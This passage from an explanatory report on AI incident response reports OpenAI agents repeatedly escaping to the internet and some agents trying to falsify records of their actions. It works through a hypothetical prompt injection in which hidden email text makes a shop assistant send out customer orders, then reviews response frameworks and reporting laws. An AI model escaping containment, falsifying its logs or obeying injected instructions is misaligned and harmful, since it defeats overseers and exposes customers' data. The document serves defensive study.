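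OpenAI applied only some of the lessons from one escape to the next. In May, July and September, agents reached the internet through a connection that OpenAI had either overlooked or provided for another purpose. Each time, OpenAI closed the route the agents had just used, but it cut frontier training off from the internet altogether only after the third escape. It could have recognized the need for this in May, when an internal team first saw agents online.

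Detection improved more. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. OpenAI says its own monitor caught the September escape. This is better evidence for the monitor than the claim about July, because the researchers couldn't have prepared it for an incident that hadn't happened. But it is only one success, reported by the company that built the monitor, and nobody can count the escapes a monitor misses.

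Stopping a system after an alarm was the last part to improve. In August OpenAI promised better tools for stopping tests, but TechSpot's report of a failed kill switch suggests that they weren't ready or didn't work in September. Control Room followed in November. By the middle of that month OpenAI was using it throughout its research systems, but was still trying to remove the 35-second delay.

OpenAI also kept searching its records, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and then reviewed about 141,000 test runs. Halting first prevents agents in new tests from repeating the same behaviour while investigators are still reviewing the old ones.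 OpenAI had the same choice on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when it had one suspicious run to stop.

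## Organising the review: Microsoft's staged process and the reporting laws

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began writing rules for which teams must respond to an alert and who may stop a run. In a 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft described a general three-stage process for AI incidents. The stages have different deadlines because a team can usually reduce the harm long before it understands the cause.

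### An hour, a day, then the source

In the first hour, the team tries to reduce active harm by blocking known harmful inputs, turning on stricter filters or restricting access. One person is in command, and doesn't have to be the best technical expert as long as everybody knows who decides. The team investigates while it contains the harm, rather than waiting for the results before acting.

Over the next 24 hours, the team looks for related cases and extends the protection to them. Five complaints about harmful images, for example, may lead the team to thousands of similar prompts in the logs. Microsoft considers automation essential because people can't read that many in a day.

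Fixing the source takes days or weeks and may mean retraining a classifier, adjusting the model or changing the system around it. Microsoft accepts the delay because the earlier measures have made the fix less urgent. Its guidance for builders of cloud applications recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage and what conditions begin and end it. Otherwise, a tired team may treat the incident as over just because the complaints have stopped.

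Block lists are only for the early response, because an attacker can reword a prompt as quickly as staff can block it. A prompt with ten replaceable words and three choices for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. Blocking a phrase that they all share would stop more of them, but would also stop harmless requests that contain it.

Microsoft also wants a watch period after each stage, with explicit criteria for ending it, because one clean test says little about a model whose answers vary. A fixed number of days is a weak criterion, since it ignores how often anybody attacks. Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it needs n failed attempts in a row, where

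0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

That takes about a week at 40 attempts a day, or two and a half months at four a day. If the attackers have stopped, the team has to make the attempts itself.

The process depends on people who may spend days reading violent or exploitative material. Microsoft recommends rotating them and scheduling breaks, partly because exhausted people make worse decisions. It acknowledges that this leaves fewer people available during the incident. It also wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm early, since an unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with a late one.

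### What general and AI-specific frameworks add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-61, a widely used guide to responding to computer security incidents. Its third revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). In 2012, when the previous edition came out, most organisations recovered within a day or two, and that edition put the lessons at the end of the response cycle. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition recommends sharing many lessons as soon as somebody learns them. For example, if investigators find that attackers are hiding instructions in PDF files, other teams whose models read PDFs need to know the same day.

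NIST's definition of an incident also suits AI fairly well, because it includes violations of "acceptable use policies" as well as threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Microsoft warns that frameworks built around those three properties miss harms such as dangerous instructions. Under NIST's definition, a jailbreak that produces a recipe for a nerve agent counts as an incident even if the attacker has stolen and damaged nothing. The revision gives teams little help with prompts or classifiers, because it leaves out most technical detail that would change too fast for a fixed document.

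The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more specific, recommending different containment for different systems. A team might reset the memory of a chatbot that retains past conversations, quarantine the documents a model retrieves, or disable an agent's tools. The coalition, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Each resulting action gets an owner and a deadline, and someone tracks it until it is finished.

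The coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft puts stopping the harm first. The two recommendations conflict only when containment destroys evidence. Disabling an agent's email tool destroys no evidence, so the team can do it at once. Wiping a chatbot's memory may erase the attacker's instructions, so it is better to disconnect the chatbot and copy its memory first.

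The coalition's sample division of duties could also cause a delay. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer does the work, but they are supposed to consult the legal team. Finding a lawyer on a Sunday could use up much of the first hour. A company can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which stops need no consultation.

An earlier framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described by Tech Policy Press (2024), deals with this by having developers define triggers and prepare a playbook before release. Its possible responses range from blocking users to shutting down the model. Few of them work for a model with publicly available weights, because the developer can't restrict copies that other people run.

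### A prompt injection from first email to regression test

A hypothetical furniture shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails. It can read the inbox, search the order database and send email to any address. At 09:12 on a Monday, a message arrives that seems to be about a sofa. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up 50 orders and send the details to an outside address. The assistant does this at 09:14. By mid-afternoon the attacker has sent 40 versions of the message, each for a different batch of orders. Twelve work, and the assistant sends out the details of 600 orders in total.

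At 10:05, the mail server raises an alert about an outgoing message full of order numbers, but the alert goes into a queue that staff check once a week. At 14:30, a customer reports a scam call from someone who knew what she had bought. Her complaint reaches the on-call engineer at 14:50. The engineer takes until 15:20 to find the manager who can authorise a stop, then turns off the assistant's ability to send email at 15:25.

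A useful review of this incident would record:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and guardrail versions | Model and injection filter unchanged for a month; on Friday the assistant gained permission to write to any address |
| Prompts and retrieved material | All 40 emails in their original form, including the hidden text, and the orders retrieved |
| Tool actions | 12 database searches and 12 outgoing messages, with their contents and addresses |
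| Classifier scores | Between 0.55 and 0.74 for the malicious emails; the filter blocks at 0.80 |
| First missed signal | The mail server's alert at 10:05 |
| Time to each decision | 5 hours 16 minutes from the first theft to the complaint, 50 minutes to the decision, 5 minutes to act |
| Harm to ordinary users from the stop | Staff sent replies by hand for two days, and 1,900 customers waited about five hours instead of two minutes |
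| Changes | An owner, a deadline and a test for each |

The shop has to save the assistant's raw output at the time, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, because rerunning the emails later may not reproduce it. The entry on harm from the stop is easy to leave out because the customers it affected weren't attacked, but it shows whether a narrower stop or a better fallback would be worth building.

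If staff had handled the missed alert at 10:05 as they later handled the complaint, they would have stopped the assistant 55 minutes later, at 11:00. Three of the 12 thefts happened before then, so stopping it would have prevented the other nine, which involved 450 orders.

The shop first restricts the assistant's permissions so that it can search only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and reply only to the address on that customer's account. The software around the model enforces both limits, so they hold even when the model follows an injected instruction. This follows a rule from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who argue that untrusted text may provide evidence or a draft but should never authorise an action by itself. The drawback is that a customer who wants an invoice sent to an accountant now has to wait for an employee to approve it.

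The second change is an alarm that pages the on-call engineer whenever the assistant tries to search several customers' orders in one conversation. The shop's logs contain only two harmless cases in the past month, so false alarms should be rare. The team also considers lowering the filter's threshold to 0.50, which would have stopped all 40 emails. A replay of old mail shows that this would also hold up about 19 of the roughly 950 harmless emails that arrive each day. With the new permissions in place, the team decides against lowering the threshold.

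Finally, the team builds a regression test from the 40 emails and many reworded versions. It runs the test on an isolated copy of the system with invented customers. The team records whether any data reaches the attacker, which the permissions should prevent every time, and how often the assistant tries to send it, which was 30% in the attack. If the team recorded only whether data got out, it wouldn't notice a model update that raised the rate of attempts to 80% until somebody loosened the permissions.

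### Several causes instead of one

The manager may still ask for the root cause, but several failures contributed. The assistant followed hidden text, the filter scored that text too low, the new permission let the data leave, and the alert went to a queue nobody was reading. Each team may prefer to blame a failure that another team was responsible for. Blaming the model alone would also not explain why 28 of the 40 emails failed against the same model on the same day.

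Insisting on one cause can delay the repair or focus it on the part that is hardest to fix. The shop can't guarantee that its assistant will never follow hidden instructions, but it can change a permission in an afternoon. It is more useful to ask how much harm would have remained without each factor. No orders would have left without Friday's permission, while 150 would still have left if someone had responded promptly to the alert. The team can use that comparison to prioritise its work.

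Some incidents have one plain defect, such as the fault that made Anthropic's test system keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A long list of contributing factors can also become an excuse for fixing only the easy ones. Under the coalition's framework, investigators determine whether an incident came from a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure or a new technique. These categories are useful as long as an incident can belong to more than one.

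### Candour, lawsuits and public accountability

The coalition recommends blameless reviews, which focus on weaknesses in the system rather than individual mistakes. If the employee who set up the weekly queue expects to be fired, they may never tell the reviewers why they did it. The reason might be that the mail server was raising 300 false alerts a day, which replacing the employee would not fix.

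But a frank review also records what the company did wrong. A customer who lost money to the scam caller could use it in court as evidence that the shop ignored a warning at 10:05. The shop's lawyers may therefore want less put in writing, or may run the review themselves so that they can claim legal privilege and keep it confidential. Either choice makes it harder to share the lessons quickly, which NIST recommends. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to seek legal guidance when an incident could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution, but that guidance doesn't remove the conflict between limiting legal risk and sharing the lessons.

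Reports to the state raise the same concern. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that New York's governor had tried to soften the liability of companies that report incidents. A company could distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled. That may encourage reporting, but it also gives companies a reason to emphasise other people's part in the failure. California's law limits this by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

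Blameless review can also protect people who should answer for a decision. An on-call engineer who misreads an ambiguous alert at night mainly needs a better alert, but customers, shareholders or a court may reasonably hold an executive responsible for knowingly running a risky test without a monitor. A review that describes every choice as a weakness of "the system" hides that responsibility. A review can support both learning and accountability if it records which role made each decision, with what information and authority, and leaves discipline to a separate process.

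### What developers must report

Incident-reporting laws give governments a right to some of this information, but they mostly cover catastrophes. For developers of the most capable models, the main laws are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

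The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

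The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for those systems apply, their providers will report to national authorities.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

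- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

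A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

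New York shares some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but sets a much shorter reporting deadline.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
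| Usual deadline | Two to 15 days | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same as California |

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on day 0, and the company's lawyers conclude on day 10 that it must be reported. If "discovery" in California means the lawyers' conclusion, the report is due on day 25. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report is due on day 3.

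All of these deadlines can expire before a review is complete. California's law allows for this by letting a developer amend its report later. The only details the reporting form must request are the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's code goes further by calling for an analysis of the causes, including the inputs and any guardrails that failed.

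### Attacks outside the duties, and reports outside public view

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 led to an 18-day shutdown, but the bypass would probably not have been reportable under any of these rules, because nobody had used it to cause serious harm. The flood of traffic against DeepSeek would also not be reportable unless the outage had led to much more serious harm. GTG-1002's espionage did damage, but it probably falls below California's threshold, because people approved its main steps and nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

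The gap is clearest for stolen weights. In California, the theft of a frontier model isn't a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt, even though the thief can remove the guardrails and use the model indefinitely. Under the EU's code, the developer would have five days to report it. The EU's definition may also cover sexualised images of real people, like those Grok produced, through its clause on fundamental rights.

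The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It caused no known injuries, so California's rule on deception is the most likely to apply. Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions during a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to bring out deception. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and a developer has an interest in deciding that it didn't. The EU's code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so it probably fits better, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

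The furniture shop has no duty under the two state laws because it didn't develop a frontier model, but it does have duties under privacy law. The coalition notes that all 50 American states have laws on notifying people of data breaches, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies if the shop serves customers there. That regulation normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority. If the 72 hours start with the complaint on Monday afternoon, the report is due on Thursday afternoon, probably before the review meeting.

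The public will not see most of what developers report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. SB 53 exempts the developers' reports from public-records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about these reports once a year.

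New York also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its annual reports start a year later, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act "expands access" to incident reports, but given the exemption, this can hardly mean public access. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and neither it nor the code requires anyone to publish incident reports.

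Confidentiality keeps jailbreaks that still work away from criminals, and developers may be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs can't read their reports. But only a few companies train models this large, so a summary that hides their identities may have to leave out most of what another developer could use. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends also submitting attack techniques to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The furniture shop could describe its hidden-text attack there without publishing its customers' orders or the name of the employee who set up the queue.
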